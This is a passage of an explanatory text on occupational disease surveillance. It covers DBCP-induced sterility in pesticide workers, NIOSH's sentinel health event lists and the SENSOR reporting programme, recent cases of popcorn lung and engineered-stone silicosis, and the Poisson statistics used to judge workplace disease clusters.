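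In late July the company and the union both asked NIOSH for a Health Hazard Evaluation, an investigation of the workplace, and NIOSH hired Whorton to extend his study to the rest of the plant. He and his colleagues eventually examined 196 men and obtained semen from 142. The typical (median) count was 45.6 million per ml among men who had worked with DBCP and 78.7 million among those who had not. The investigators could estimate the length of exposure for 126 of the 142:

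| Time exposed to DBCP | Men | Men with counts below 40 million per ml |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | 4 (11%) |
| 1–6 months | 48 | 11 (23%) |
| 6–24 months | 14 | 7 (50%) |
| 24–42 months | 12 | 8 (67%) |
| 43 months or more | 17 | 14 (82%) |

These figures have weaknesses. The plant had few reliable exposure records from before 1976, so the investigators relied on the men's memories. They also did not see 112 of the 310 people at risk, and men who were worried about their fertility may have been more willing to come forward.

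Some men with few or no sperm had never worked in the agricultural chemical division, but they too had been exposed to DBCP, which strengthened the case against it. They had either applied it in the fields or worked in another part of the plant where, for two or three years in the early 1960s, the company had added it to fertiliser pellets.

NIOSH also looked for a blood test that could replace the sperm count, since many men did not want to give semen. The hormone FSH was a poor substitute because it rose clearly only in men with almost no sperm. Testing for it identified 16 of 32 men whose counts were below 20 million.

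### Sixteen years of animal evidence

Dow and Shell, the main manufacturers, had known since 1958 that DBCP damaged the testes of rats. Their toxicologists published the results in 1961. The rats breathed DBCP for seven hours a day, five days a week, for ten weeks. At 10 ppm, their testes weighed 49% less than normal. At 5 ppm, the lowest dose, they weighed 18.6% less, which could have been due to chance.

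The toxicologists recommended keeping DBCP in workplace air below 1 ppm. This was a fifth of the lowest dose they had tested, but they had no experiment showing that it was safe. They also warned that DBCP passes through the skin and advised "close observation" of workers' health until there was more experience with the chemical.

Nobody followed that advice. Bingham and Monforton found that neither factory workers nor sprayers were under medical surveillance. The product label told users not to breathe the vapour but did not mention the testes. Shell had argued that people would know when there was too much DBCP in the air because they could smell it at 1.7 ppm, but that concentration was already well above the recommended limit.

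In early 1977 the air in the Lathrop division contained about 0.4 ppm of DBCP, averaged over an eight-hour day. That was within the recommended limit, yet men who worked there had become sterile. It is unclear whether breathing 0.4 ppm was enough to cause this, because nobody knew the levels in earlier years and the men also got DBCP on their skin. One of them, Farnham Soto, told Trost that they handled it like water and flicked puddles of it around with their fingers.

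Soto did not think his department heads understood the danger, and an Occidental vice-president told Trost that the company had not known. The company had an interest in saying so because it faced many lawsuits. But the union, which had no such interest, also told the NIOSH conference that managers at Lathrop had received only the general warnings on the label. The toxicologists had published their findings in a scientific journal in 1961, but apparently nobody had passed them on to the workers.

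Medical surveillance would have had a good chance of catching this hazard, because DBCP reduced sperm counts within a year or so and doctors could measure the effect with a simple test. The first angiosarcomas at Louisville, by contrast, took more than a decade to appear. Bobby Craft, who had worked at NIOSH, told the conference that there had been enough information "some time ago" to prevent the problem.

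### Other plants, and a laboratory error

Whorton telephoned Dow in mid-July 1977, and Dow arranged sperm counts at its plant in Magnolia, Arkansas, where it made DBCP. Of 86 men tested, 21 had no sperm. These included 14 of the 18 men with the heaviest exposure, such as packaging and warehouse workers, but only one of 25 office staff. Dow and Shell both stopped production on 12 August. Researchers in Israel later examined 23 workers at a DBCP factory and found abnormal counts in 18, including 12 men with no sperm.

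NIOSH concluded that the Lathrop records alone could not have proved that DBCP was responsible. Evidence from Magnolia helped because workers there manufactured DBCP but were not exposed to the same wide range of pesticides as Lathrop's workers, although they too had contact with ethylene dibromide.

Shell's first tests in Denver found alarmingly low sperm counts in men who had worked with DBCP, but counts were just as low in office staff and others who had not. Without this comparison group, Shell might have blamed DBCP for the low counts. Larry Lipshultz, a urologist who advised Shell, visited the laboratory and found that the technician had been examining samples before the semen had liquefied, which takes 20 to 30 minutes.

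Comparison groups also mattered because doctors did not agree on what a normal sperm count was. At Shell's plant in Mobile, Alabama, 18% of exposed men had counts below 20 million, close to the figure in one published survey of American men. The result looked worse when it was later compared with that of unexposed men from the plant, only 9% of whom had counts that low.

### Recovery

Many men with low sperm counts recovered after they stopped working with DBCP, but most of those with no sperm did not. Hwang and colleagues review the follow-up studies. After one year, six of nine men with low counts had recovered, but none of 12 men with no sperm had. In a group followed for 17 years, three of nine men who started with no sperm recovered. Hwang and colleagues call the damage "prolonged yet reversible", which is too optimistic for the six who had still not recovered.

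Trout was one of the men whose fertility returned, and his second son was born in 1978. Trout himself died of a brain tumour the following year. His widow blamed the pesticides, but sperm counts could not show whether DBCP also causes cancer in people. Whorton told the NIOSH conference that researchers would have to follow exposed workers for years to find out. In 1999, IARC classified DBCP as possibly carcinogenic to humans, based on clear evidence from animals.

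### The new limit

On 23 August 1977 the union asked OSHA for an emergency standard. OSHA issued one on 9 September that limited DBCP in workplace air to 10 parts per billion (ppb), a hundredth of the level the toxicologists had recommended in 1961. In March 1978 it adopted a permanent standard that lowered the limit to 1 ppb, prohibited skin or eye contact with DBCP, and required employers to provide regular medical examinations.

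OSHA set the DBCP limit at 1 ppb without knowing whether men's fertility was safe at that level, because no study had measured individual doses well enough to show it. Officials also had evidence that DBCP caused cancer in two animal species, and they knew from experience with another chemical that employers could keep exposure that low.

The rule met much less resistance than the vinyl chloride limit, and nobody challenged it effectively. The National Peach Council did write to Bingham suggesting that employers give the work to people who no longer wanted children, including volunteers who would otherwise pay for a vasectomy, but she did not take up the idea.

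### Farm workers in the United States

Factory workers were a small part of the population at risk. The union put the number of DBCP workers in the United States at more than 3,000, but farmers and hired applicators across the country also used the chemical, about 10 million pounds of it in 1974. If the Lathrop men were a sentinel population, their cases warned of a risk to these users as well.

Farm users generally breathed much less DBCP than workers in the Lathrop division, where the air contained about 400 ppb. In September 1977 Shell staff treated a five-acre field and measured 8 ppb in the air around the tractor driver and 34 ppb around his helper. But when a tank overflowed during the trial, the concentration around the man who cleaned it up reached 1,340 ppb.

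The results from farm workers were mixed. Nine of 14 applicators whom Whorton tested at Occidental had sperm counts below 40 million, and two had no sperm. A California study of 96 men found lower counts in those who had applied DBCP for more than two months in the previous year, but no increase in infertility. A study of DBCP users in six states found median counts of 2.7 million in applicators and 17.8 million in farmers, compared with 73 million in salesmen. But its reference group came from New York City, and the occupations may have differed in other ways that affect sperm.

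The EPA moved to suspend DBCP in September 1977 without waiting for clearer results, and banned it in 1979 except on pineapples in Hawaii, where use continued until 1985. The exception let NIOSH study lower doses. Landrigan and colleagues compared sperm counts before and after a fumigation season in field workers, maintenance workers and plantation staff who did not handle DBCP. Most field workers breathed air containing less than 1 ppb of DBCP. Average counts fell by about 1 million per ml in all three groups, so the preliminary results showed no effect of DBCP. The study only modestly supports the 1 ppb limit, because it covered one season and could not detect damage from earlier ones.

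These studies are consistent with what happened in the factories. The men with the most contact with DBCP tended to have the lowest sperm counts, and the group with the least contact showed no detectable effect.

### Banana plantations abroad

Companies kept manufacturing DBCP for use elsewhere after the United States banned its use. By 1969 the Standard Fruit Company, later part of Dole, was already using it on a large scale on banana plantations in Costa Rica and Honduras. The containers had English labels with no warning about sterility, and many of the sprayers could not read in any language. Plantations in Latin America, the Philippines and parts of Africa continued to use DBCP after 1977, when American regulators had acted and the evidence was public. Bingham and Monforton report that by the 1990s tens of thousands of plantation workers were said to have suffered reproductive harm.

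No one knows how many of these workers DBCP harmed. A 1980 study in Costa Rica began with 72 men who had applied DBCP and had gone to a clinic because they could not father children. Those with more exposure had lower sperm counts, but the researchers did not explain how they measured exposure and did not account for the men's ages. It is also hard to recruit volunteers for such studies. *Parallel assessment of male reproductive function in workers and wild rats* examined the effects of other pesticides on banana workers in Guadeloupe, but only 17% of the men invited took part.

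Six factory workers from Lathrop won substantial damages from Dow in 1983. Plantation workers also sued, with mixed results. In some later cases from Central America, investigators found falsified laboratory reports and plaintiffs who claimed to be sterile but had fathered children. In 2009 a federal judge in Florida wrote that studies had linked DBCP to a complete absence of sperm only in factory workers, not in farm workers.

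Hwang and colleagues similarly argue that lasting harm to agricultural workers remains unproven. One of them is Lipshultz, the urologist who advised Shell in 1977. Their criticisms of the Costa Rican study are reasonable, but it is the only study of banana workers they discuss, and its faults do not show that plantation workers were safe. At Lathrop, the investigators had a list of employees, a laboratory they could check, and coworkers who had never handled DBCP. Without similar evidence from the plantations, neither the workers nor the companies could establish how much damage the spraying had done.

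## How was chance discovery turned into a surveillance system?

A plant physician noticed the harm done by vinyl chloride, and a group of workers noticed the harm done by DBCP. No agency had been looking for either. In 1983 David Rutstein of Harvard Medical School and a group of NIOSH staff proposed a more regular way to find such harm. They published a list of diseases that work can cause, so that doctors and health departments could check their patients and records against it and investigate the matches.

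### From maternal deaths to occupational disease

Rutstein first developed the idea for medicine in general. In 1976 he and his colleagues drew up a table of sentinel health events to measure the quality of medical care. *Sentinel Health Events (Occupational)* (Rutstein, Mullan and colleagues, 1984; a reprint of the 1983 paper) explains how they chose the conditions. A practising doctor had to be able to recognize each one fairly easily, and good care should have prevented or controlled it. A single case was then enough reason to ask "Why did this happen?" and to look for causes that someone could correct.

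A group of obstetricians in New York City set a precedent in the 1930s by reviewing every maternal death. Maternal mortality then fell rapidly. Mullan and Murthy (1991), in *Occupational Sentinel Health Events*, credit the reviews with the fall, while Rutstein and colleagues say only that it came afterwards. The first effective drugs against bacterial infections also came into use that decade, so the reviews were probably not the only cause.

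Another problem was doctors' failure to recognize work-related illness. Rutstein and colleagues cite a test of 67 physicians taking a one-week course in lung pathology, more than half of them board-certified pathologists. Only six correctly diagnosed a slide chosen as a straightforward example of asbestosis, the lung scarring caused by asbestos, while 75 to 80% correctly diagnosed "mystery" cases of non-occupational disease. In the 1990s, the average American medical student still received only six hours of occupational medicine in four years, according to the ILO Encyclopaedia's *Record Systems and Surveillance*.

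### The fifty conditions

To enter the 1983 list, a disease needed scientific literature documenting the agent that caused it and the industries and occupations involved. It also needed a code in the ninth revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-9), which hospitals and registrars used to record diagnoses and causes of death. A panel of consultants reviewed the candidates. Fifty conditions passed, and some of the others went onto a holding list for later review.

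The compilers applied the first criterion somewhat flexibly. For example, they listed the agent for nasal cancer in the boot and shoe industry as "unknown", because the excess of cancer in the trade was well documented even though its cause was not.

The compilers divided the conditions into two classes. Some diseases are unlikely to occur without exposure at work. Others have causes both at work and elsewhere, and they marked these with an "(O)" to show that a work history was necessary. The table below gives examples.

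| Condition | Class | Workers listed | Agent listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal workers' pneumoconiosis (lung disease from coal dust) | Occupational by nature | Coal miners | Coal dust |
| Mesothelioma | Occupational by nature | Asbestos industries and users | Asbestos |
| Angiosarcoma of the liver | Occupational by nature | Vinyl chloride polymerization workers, vintners | Vinyl chloride, arsenical pesticides |
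| Lung cancer | Needs a work history | Among others, asbestos workers, uranium miners and nickel smelters | Among others, asbestos and nickel |
| Bladder cancer | Needs a work history | Rubber and dye workers | Benzidine and related chemicals |
| Hearing loss from noise | Needs a work history | Workers exposed to excessive noise | Excessive noise |

The division is slightly too simple. Angiosarcoma of the liver counts as occupational by nature, although the medical use of thorium dioxide could also cause it. Such exceptions were rare enough that a single case of a disease in this group still justified asking about the patient's work.

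The list also states whether prevention, treatment or both could avert the illness, the disability and the early death. For instance, tuberculosis in a hospital worker is preventable, and treatment can keep it from disabling or killing the patient. Doctors could look up diseases by a patient's job, such as coke oven work, or by a substance the patient had handled, such as benzene.

### Sorting one death certificate

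Every condition had an ICD code, so a computer could search existing records. Suppose a man dies of lung cancer and his death certificate gives his usual occupation as uranium miner. Staff at the state registry enter the cause of death as 162, the ICD-9 code that covers lung cancer, and also code his industry and occupation.

The program finds 162 on the list with an (O), so it compares the man's job with the jobs listed for lung cancer. Uranium mining is one of them, so the program flags the certificate as a possible SHE(O). Rutstein and colleagues recommended that the registry then forward it to the state's occupational safety officials or epidemiologist, who would decide whether to follow it up.

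The program would not have flagged the man's death certificate if he had been a schoolteacher. It would have flagged a death from coal workers' pneumoconiosis whatever job the certificate listed, because that diagnosis is enough to show a link with work.

A flagged certificate is only a reason to investigate. The miner may have smoked, which the certificate does not record. An investigator would have to find out where he had worked and when, how much radiation he had received, and whether other men from the same mine had fallen ill.

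Some codes were also too broad for a computer to identify the disease alone. The code for angiosarcoma of the liver, 155, covered every cancer of the liver and its bile ducts, so someone had to read the diagnosis itself to separate the rare tumour from the common ones. The method depended on that diagnosis being correct. Doctors had mistaken two of the four Louisville cancers for cirrhosis, which was not on the list, so without autopsies the computer would not have flagged those men.

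### Gaps in the records

Rutstein and colleagues acknowledged that the necessary information was often missing. A survey published in 1981 found that only 12 states routinely coded industry or occupation on all death certificates. Mullan and Murthy put the number for 1983 at four, probably because they counted only states that coded both. Another 30 states had begun coding by the time they wrote. A state without these codes could still find deaths from coal workers' pneumoconiosis or mesothelioma, but it could not sort its lung cancer deaths by occupation.

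Even a complete death certificate gives only the "last" or "usual" occupation, so investigators have to guess the person's exposures from a job title. The Louisville worker who died of angiosarcoma in 1969 had worked at the plant for a few years and left in the 1950s. If his certificate named a later job, nothing on it would have pointed to vinyl chloride.

Latency is another problem. Mesothelioma typically appears 35 years or more after first exposure to asbestos, according to the ILO Encyclopaedia. By then the workplace may have changed completely, and Rutstein and colleagues warned that a case might no longer lead investigators to a hazard they could remove.

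Death certificates also miss many cases of known occupational diseases. The ILO Encyclopaedia describes a study of insulation workers in the United States and Canada, whose heavy asbestos exposure was well known. Between 1977 and 1986, their death certificates listed asbestosis as the cause of 123 deaths. When researchers examined medical records, X-rays and tissue, they attributed 259 deaths to it. Many people also live with these diseases for years. In New York State in the mid-1980s, an average of 1,049 people a year were hospitalized with dust diseases of the lung, while only 95 deaths a year were recorded from them.

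Hospital records therefore offered a better way to find serious disease in living people, although they seldom gave the patient's job. In New Jersey, Kenneth Rosenman used them to find people with silicosis, a scarring of the lungs caused by silica dust, and then evaluated the places where they had worked. Most had never measured silica in the air, had never been inspected by OSHA and did not test workers for silicosis. Doctors had known about the disease for generations, but Rosenman discovered which employers were still causing it. The SHE(O) list was well suited to finding such employers.

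### Why a new hazard is not on the list

The list includes only diseases that researchers have already linked to work. A health department can use it to find a known hazard that has persisted or returned, but even with complete records, the list would miss a disease that nobody has yet linked to a job. Laboratory data could not fill this gap. In the 1980s, the US National Research Council found no toxicity information for about 80% of the 60,000 chemicals in commercial use.

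The entry rules for the 1991 revision kept new findings off the list. Mullan and Murthy accepted sound epidemiological studies with suitable comparison groups. They accepted case reports only if more than one report described a similar industry and occupation, and lung cancer studies only if researchers had taken smoking into account. They put a single report of cases from one workplace "on hold" until better studies confirmed it. Of the 314 articles they reviewed, 106 contributed to the new list and 85 went on hold.

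Under these rules, the CDC's February 1974 report on four men at one Louisville plant would have been put on hold. The policy was reasonable for a reference work, since many small clusters are due to chance and false leads would waste investigators' time. But it meant a hazard could be listed only after someone else had discovered it and others had confirmed it. Male infertility from DBCP, for example, was listed only after the Lathrop workers had discovered it.

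Rare diseases are a partial exception, because a search by disease can reveal a new agent when the disease is unusual enough. If a list in 1974 had already included angiosarcoma of the liver because arsenic can cause it, the deaths at Louisville would have stood out even though vinyl chloride was not yet a listed cause. The same search would not have worked for infertility, which is common and does not lead to a death certificate.

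Researchers can also search records without a list, by comparing causes of death across all occupations. According to the ILO Encyclopaedia, Samuel Milham did this for men who died in Washington State between 1950 and 1979, and found that leukaemia made up a larger share of deaths than expected in 10 of 11 occupations with probable exposure to electric and magnetic fields. NIOSH and two partner agencies later analysed 1.7 million deaths in 24 states and reported several new associations between jobs and diseases. Such searches can find unexpected associations to investigate, but they do not prove that a job causes a disease. With hundreds of combinations of job and disease, some will look unusual by chance, and death certificates do not record other influences such as smoking.

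For most new hazards, then, the first warning still has to come from a clinician who notices something odd, workers who complain, or investigators who visit a workplace without assuming what they will find.

### The list after 1983

The list grew to 64 conditions in its 1991 edition. Eleven were new, and the compilers split one group of allergic lung diseases into four entries. Seven of the additions were infections, including HIV in health care workers and "fish fancier's finger", a skin infection that people catch from aquariums. Another new entry covered damage to single nerves, including carpal tunnel syndrome, in which pressure on a nerve at the wrist causes pain and numbness in the hand.

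Carpal tunnel syndrome also showed a weakness in using ICD codes. Mullan and Murthy noted that the classification began as a way to record causes of death, so it did not adequately cover conditions that disable people without killing them. They modified some of the codes to work around this.

The list then had no major revision for about 25 years. Harrison and Muzaffar (2017), in *Sentinel Health Event (Occupational)*, proposed an update based on the tenth revision of the ICD. The two physicians, both at the California Department of Public Health, matched the old entries to the new codes and then searched the entire classification for conditions to add. They hoped doctors could report cases more easily if electronic health records included patients' industry and occupation.

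### SENSOR and the doctors who report

Sorting death certificates identifies illness only after the worker has died, so NIOSH also tried to get reports from doctors while patients were alive. By 1913, 15 states already required doctors to report some occupational diseases. But *Mandatory Reporting of Occupational Diseases by Clinicians* (Freund, Seligman and colleagues, 1989) describes a system that seldom led to action. A 1985 study found that 32 states had mandatory or voluntary reporting, but only ten used the reports to intervene, and none had checked how often doctors reported. Doctors also had reasons not to report, since doing so might involve them in a lawsuit or breach a worker's confidentiality.

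In 1987 NIOSH began funding the Sentinel Event Notification System for Occupational Risks (SENSOR), and ten states were taking part by the following year. Baker (1988) explains in *Sentinel event notification system for occupational risks* that each programme recruited "sentinel providers", such as clinics and specialists likely to see the diseases in question, instead of relying on every doctor in the state. These providers reported cases to a surveillance centre, usually in the state health department.

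The centre could then advise on the patient's care, arrange tests for coworkers with similar exposure, and have someone inspect and improve the workplace. NIOSH's *Surveillance in Occupational Health and Safety* (1989) calls this response the heart of the concept.

NIOSH chose six conditions: silicosis, occupational asthma, pesticide poisoning, lead poisoning, carpal tunnel syndrome and hearing loss from noise. According to Baker, a condition should ideally be due to work in a high percentage of cases, be reasonably frequent, be easy to diagnose without sophisticated tests, appear fairly soon after exposure and be potentially reversible. Baker admits that most of the six failed at least one of these criteria. Silicosis, for example, usually takes years to develop and is irreversible. The criteria still favoured hazards on which a health department could act quickly, so angiosarcoma of the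 liver would have been a very poor candidate.

CDC's *Occupational Disease Surveillance* gives early results for asthma in three states:

| State | Period | Reports of occupational asthma | What follow-up found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | September 1988 – August 1989 | 101 | 97 coworkers with suggestive symptoms at eight workplaces |
| Colorado | October 1987 – December 1989 | 87 | Not given for asthma |
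| New Jersey | June 1988 – October 1989 | 66 possible cases | Inadequate engineering controls at seven of the first eight workplaces, and 35 coworkers with work-related breathing symptoms |

Michigan had received only 18 reports from 1984 to 1986, although its reporting law was already in force. A rise this steep almost certainly came from better reporting rather than an epidemic. The coworkers are stronger evidence that the system was useful, because nobody had reported them and they were still at risk. However, they described their symptoms in interviews, so some may not have had occupational asthma.

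SENSOR also found known diseases in workplaces that the lists did not link to them. In Michigan, follow-up identified sugar beet pulp processing as a new setting for occupational asthma. In Colorado, two case reports led investigators to 14 probable cases of hypersensitivity pneumonitis, an allergic inflammation of the lungs, among workers at an indoor swimming pool. That disease was not one of NIOSH's six conditions, but Colorado had made it reportable and let doctors use the programme to report unusual clusters. The programme could make such discoveries because doctors could report an illness without first matching it to a known cause.

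The counts are harder to use for measuring trends. *Development of a Surveillance Program for Occupational Pesticide Poisoning* describes a Texas programme built on the SENSOR model, in which confirmed cases rose from 9 workers in 1987 to 99 in 1996. The figures cannot show whether poisoning itself became more common. Fine (1999), in *Surveillance and Occupational Health*, points out that sentinel reports usually lack the number of people at risk, so nobody can calculate a rate from them. Fewer reports of high blood lead could likewise mean cleaner workplaces, fewer lead workers or less effective surveillance.

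### Health Hazard Evaluations

SENSOR needed a doctor to make the first report, but workers can request a Health Hazard Evaluation themselves. NIOSH conducts these evaluations under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970. An employer, a union or any three current employees may request one, and a single employee may do so if the workplace has three or fewer. Employees can ask NIOSH not to reveal their names to the employer. Government agencies can also ask for help.

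Requesters do not have to know the cause or even have a diagnosis. They can describe symptoms or a substance that worries them, and NIOSH decides whether to send advice or visit. Investigators may enter the workplace, measure exposures, examine records and speak to employees in private. They can also offer workers voluntary medical tests. If an employer refuses entry, NIOSH can go to court.

NIOSH can investigate a workplace and recommend changes, but it cannot order them or fine an employer. Those powers belong to OSHA and the states. In practice, an evaluation is a way to learn about a hazard, and how much it protects workers depends on what employers and regulators do with the findings.

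Surveillance can also lead to an evaluation. Freund and colleagues report that Ohio's records of compensation claims for lead poisoning led NIOSH to a bronze and aluminium company in Orrville. Investigators identified possible exposures in both the plant and the surrounding neighbourhood, so a search for sick workers uncovered a potential risk to other people.

### Lung disease from butter flavouring

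In May 2000 an occupational medicine specialist told Missouri's health department about eight people with severe lung disease who had all worked at the same microwave popcorn factory. Four were on waiting lists for lung transplants. Their illness resembled bronchiolitis obliterans, in which scarring permanently narrows the smallest airways. The state asked NIOSH for help, and CDC published an account of the investigation in April 2002.

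NIOSH tested current workers and found that airway obstruction was about three times as common as in the general population. Among workers who had never smoked, it was about eleven times as common. Obstruction was more common in workers with greater cumulative exposure to diacetyl, a chemical that gives butter flavouring its taste and smell. Rats that breathed vapour from the flavouring also had airway damage.

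No search of the SHE(O) list would have found this hazard. The 1991 edition had an entry for acute lung injury from fumes and vapours, with agents such as chlorine and ammonia, but it did not mention flavourings or popcorn. The eight patients were also still alive, so a computer search of death certificates would have missed them. The first alert came from a clinician who had seen several workers from one factory, much as it had at Louisville.

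An open-ended investigation may not find the cause either. In the mid-1980s, NIOSH had visited an Indiana plant that made flavourings for bakeries, after two young workers there developed a similar disease. The investigators suspected something in the workplace but did not identify the agent. Their successors had far more evidence, with eight cases at a factory where one flavouring dominated the exposure.

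### Silicosis from engineered stone

Engineered stone is a different test, because the original 1983 list already paired silicosis with silica, naming quarrying, sandblasting, mining and the metal and ceramics industries. Manufacturers make the stone, which became popular for kitchen worktops, by binding crushed quartz with resin. It can contain more than 90% silica, and workers who cut or grind it dry breathe in large amounts of very fine dust.

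Doctors still gave the early warnings. In 2012, physicians at a lung transplant centre in Israel described 25 patients with silicosis, seen since 1997, who had worked with engineered stone. The first case reported in the United States was a 37-year-old worktop maker in Texas in 2014. In September 2019, the CDC described 18 cases from California, Colorado, Texas and Washington, including two deaths.

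Surveillance did make one of the connections. California's health department found its first case by searching hospital discharge records for silicosis, the method Rosenman had used in New Jersey three decades earlier. This search for a listed disease worked as intended, but the man had gone into hospital in 2017 and died before the department identified him.

Misdiagnosis caused part of the delay. Doctors initially gave more than half of the 52 Californian patients described in a 2023 study another diagnosis, such as tuberculosis or pneumonia. Ten of the 52 had died. The median age of the whole group was 45, which does not fit the usual picture of silicosis as a disease of older men from mines and foundries.

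Exposure surveillance might have given an earlier warning, since dust can be measured before anyone falls ill. Fine reports that the share of OSHA's silica samples above the legal limit in general industry fell from 27.2% in 1979–84 to 18.2% in 1993–94. But the later figure was based on only 858 samples, and the readings above the limit were very high. NIOSH had conducted only two representative national surveys of workplace hazards, the second in 1981–83, before engineered stone was common in American kitchens.

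The case count has continued to rise, and by late 2025 California had identified more than 400 silicosis cases among stone workers since 2019, with more than 20 deaths. In the whole United States in 1991, silicosis from any source was the underlying cause of 153 deaths, according to the ILO Encyclopaedia. California's figures depend partly on how actively the state looks for cases, so they cannot show how many workers are ill in states that look less.

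### NIOSH since the cuts of 2025

These methods all need people to receive reports and visit workplaces. On 1 April 2025 the US Department of Health and Human Services announced layoffs of most of NIOSH's staff, roughly 900 people. The institute stopped accepting new requests for Health Hazard Evaluations. Workers with an unexplained illness could still complain to OSHA, but OSHA mainly enforces existing rules, which may not cover a new hazard.

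The department reversed part of the decision within weeks. In May it brought back more than 300 employees, and a federal judge in West Virginia ordered it to restore the division that monitors miners for lung disease. In January 2026 it withdrew the remaining layoff notices.

That decision restored jobs but did not by itself restore the programmes. Some staff had retired or found other work during the nine months of uncertainty, and field investigations depend on experienced teams of physicians, industrial hygienists and laboratory scientists. It is unclear how much of its investigative capacity NIOSH has recovered. State health departments can continue to collect reports without NIOSH, as California has done with silicosis, but few could replace a team that can enter a workplace anywhere in the country.

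## What can a small watched workforce reveal, and what will it miss?

When someone reports several similar illnesses at one workplace, investigators have to judge whether so many cases could have arisen by chance, which depends heavily on how common the disease is. Four cases of a very rare cancer can be strong evidence of a hazard, while six extra cases of a common one may be a coincidence. A workforce with no cases may still be at considerable risk.

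### Cases expected and cases observed

Statisticians write the number of cases expected if the work does no harm as λ (the Greek letter lambda). If cases occur independently and each person's risk is small, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of seeing k or more cases by chance:

P(k or more) = 1 − e^(−λ) × [1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λ^(k−1)/(k−1)!]

Here e is about 2.718, and k! means k × (k−1) × … × 1. The quantity after the minus sign is the probability of fewer than k cases.

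At a background rate of one case per 1,000 people a year, a workforce observed for 2,000 person-years would be expected to have two cases. Under a Poisson model, about one in seven such workforces would have four or more cases without any hazard.

### Four cases of a very rare cancer

CDC estimated that about 25 people a year developed angiosarcoma of the liver in the United States, or one in every 8.4 million of the roughly 210 million people who lived there at the time. The polymerization section at Louisville employed about 270 people, and CDC described four cases there that were identified over 6.3 years. At the national rate, the expected number of cases in those roughly 1,700 person-years is 0.0002, and the probability of four or more is about one in 14 quadrillion.

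This figure exaggerates the evidence, because nobody had chosen the section or the period in advance. Schulte, Ehrenberg and Singal (1987), in *Investigation of Occupational Cancer Clusters*, reviewed 61 NIOSH investigations of suspected clusters and found that investigators tended to start counting at the first known case and to study the most convenient group that included all the cases, such as everyone in a building. That leaves out the neighbouring departments and earlier years in which nobody fell ill, so the excess looks larger than it is.

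A fairer calculation covers all 1,183 employees at the Louisville plant and all 36 years since the polymerization section opened in 1938. This raises the expected number of cases to about 0.005, but the probability of four or more is still about one in 36 billion. The four cases don't include the employee who died of this cancer in 1964 or the former employee who died of it in 1969.

A second objection is that some workplace will have a striking cluster by chance if there are enough workplaces, but this is unlikely to explain the Louisville cluster. In the early 1970s OSHA covered about 5 million workplaces and a projected 38 million workers, according to Halperin and Frazier. That many workers could fill about 32,000 plants the size of the one in Louisville. The probability that at least one of those plants would have four angiosarcomas by chance is about one in a million. It rises to about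 one in 11,000 if a cluster of any of 100 equally rare diseases would have attracted the same attention.

The background rate could be wrong too. Doctors had mistaken two of the four Louisville cancers for cirrhosis, so they had probably missed cases elsewhere. If the true national total were ten times CDC's estimate, the expected number at the plant would be 0.05 and the probability of four cases there would be about one in 4 million. Coincidence would be barely plausible if all these generous assumptions were true at once.

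New cases answer these objections better than more arithmetic does. Schulte and colleagues advise against testing a suspicion on the same cases that raised it. At Louisville, screening found two more men with angiosarcoma in February 1974, after investigators had already named the plant and the disease. Even if screening had picked up ten years' worth of cases at once, the expected number would have been 0.0014, and the probability of two or more would have been about one in a million. The calculation doesn't have to be corrected for the thousands of other workplaces, because nobody was searching them for the oddest result.

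### Why most suspected clusters lead nowhere

Few clusters are as clear as this one. NIOSH found more cancers than expected in 16 of the 61 investigations that Schulte and colleagues reviewed. Eight of these excesses were statistically significant, which by the usual convention means that chance would produce one so large less than 5% of the time. Five had a plausible cause in the workplace, but none of those five was statistically significant.

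The statistically significant excesses included several in offices and one in a department store, where investigators found no relevant exposure or the cancers had appeared too soon. The plausible excesses were at factories and a newspaper printing plant, but they involved too few extra cases to rule out chance. In another investigation, of firefighters who had attended a fire at a chemical dump, one of the reported cancers had occurred before the fire.

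NIOSH's later experience was similar. *Health Hazard Evaluations of occupational cancer cluster concerns* (Shi, Rinsky and colleagues, 2023) covers 174 evaluations from 2001 to 2020. Investigators reached a conclusion in 158 and found no cluster in 151 of those. In the other seven, they could not confirm that the workers had been exposed to a carcinogen on the job. Most requests concerned cancers of several organs, which are less likely to have a single cause.

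These results do not prove that the 151 workplaces were safe. Investigators visited the site in only 13% of the 174 evaluations and reviewed records in 36%. Schulte and colleagues also point out that a new hazard may look implausible at first, because too little time has passed for it to cause cancer.

### A moderate excess of a common disease

Suppose investigators expect 20 lung cancers in a workforce and find 26. At a background rate of one case per 1,000 people a year, 20 expected cases would require 20,000 person-years, such as 2,000 workers followed for ten years. If the work had no effect, the probability of 26 or more cases would be about 0.11, so most investigators would not treat this as evidence of a hazard. But if the work had raised the rate by 30%, it would have caused about six cancers, more than the four that drew attention to vinyl chloride.

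The table below shows how the chance of detecting a hazard improves with larger numbers. The second column gives the smallest number of cases that chance alone would produce less than 5% of the time. The last two columns give the probability of reaching that number if the hazard is real.

| Expected cases without a hazard | Cases needed | Probability of reaching it if the hazard adds 30% | Probability of reaching it if the hazard doubles the rate |
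|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4% | 14% |
| 5 | 10 | 12% | 54% |
| 20 | 29 | 30% | 97% |
| 80 | 96 | 80% | More than 99% |

A study with 20 expected cases would miss a 30% excess about seven times in ten. Investigators would need about four times as many person-years to have a good chance of finding it. They can get these by combining several plants or following workers for longer.

A very large excess can stand out even in a small group. *Health status of male steel workers at an electric arc furnace (EAF)* reports eight deaths from lung cancer at a steelworks in Trentino, Italy, where 2.39 were expected. The Poisson probability of eight or more is about 0.003, while the researchers' own test gave 0.01. They had little information on smoking, but they doubted that differences in lifestyle could explain such a high death rate.

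Their reasoning follows a general rule, given in the ILO Encyclopaedia's *Epidemiology* chapter, that smoking is unlikely to account for a large excess of disease in an occupational group, though a modest difference in smoking could produce a 30% excess. Smoking habits can also hide a hazard. Glass blowers, for example, tend to smoke less than the general population, so their overall lung cancer rate might look normal even if a substance caused some cases among them.

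### When nobody has fallen ill

Zero cases are consistent with a range of risks. If each person has a risk r of some harm, the probability that n people all escape it is (1 − r)^n. To find the highest risk reasonably compatible with zero cases, statisticians set this probability at 0.05 and solve for r. The answer is close to 3/n, because a group with three expected cases has about a 5% chance of having none.

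This is the rule of three, which the Canadian statistician James Hanley set out in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it for groups of more than 30. It also works fairly well for smaller groups. In a group of 20, it gives an upper limit of 15%, compared with an exact figure of 14%.

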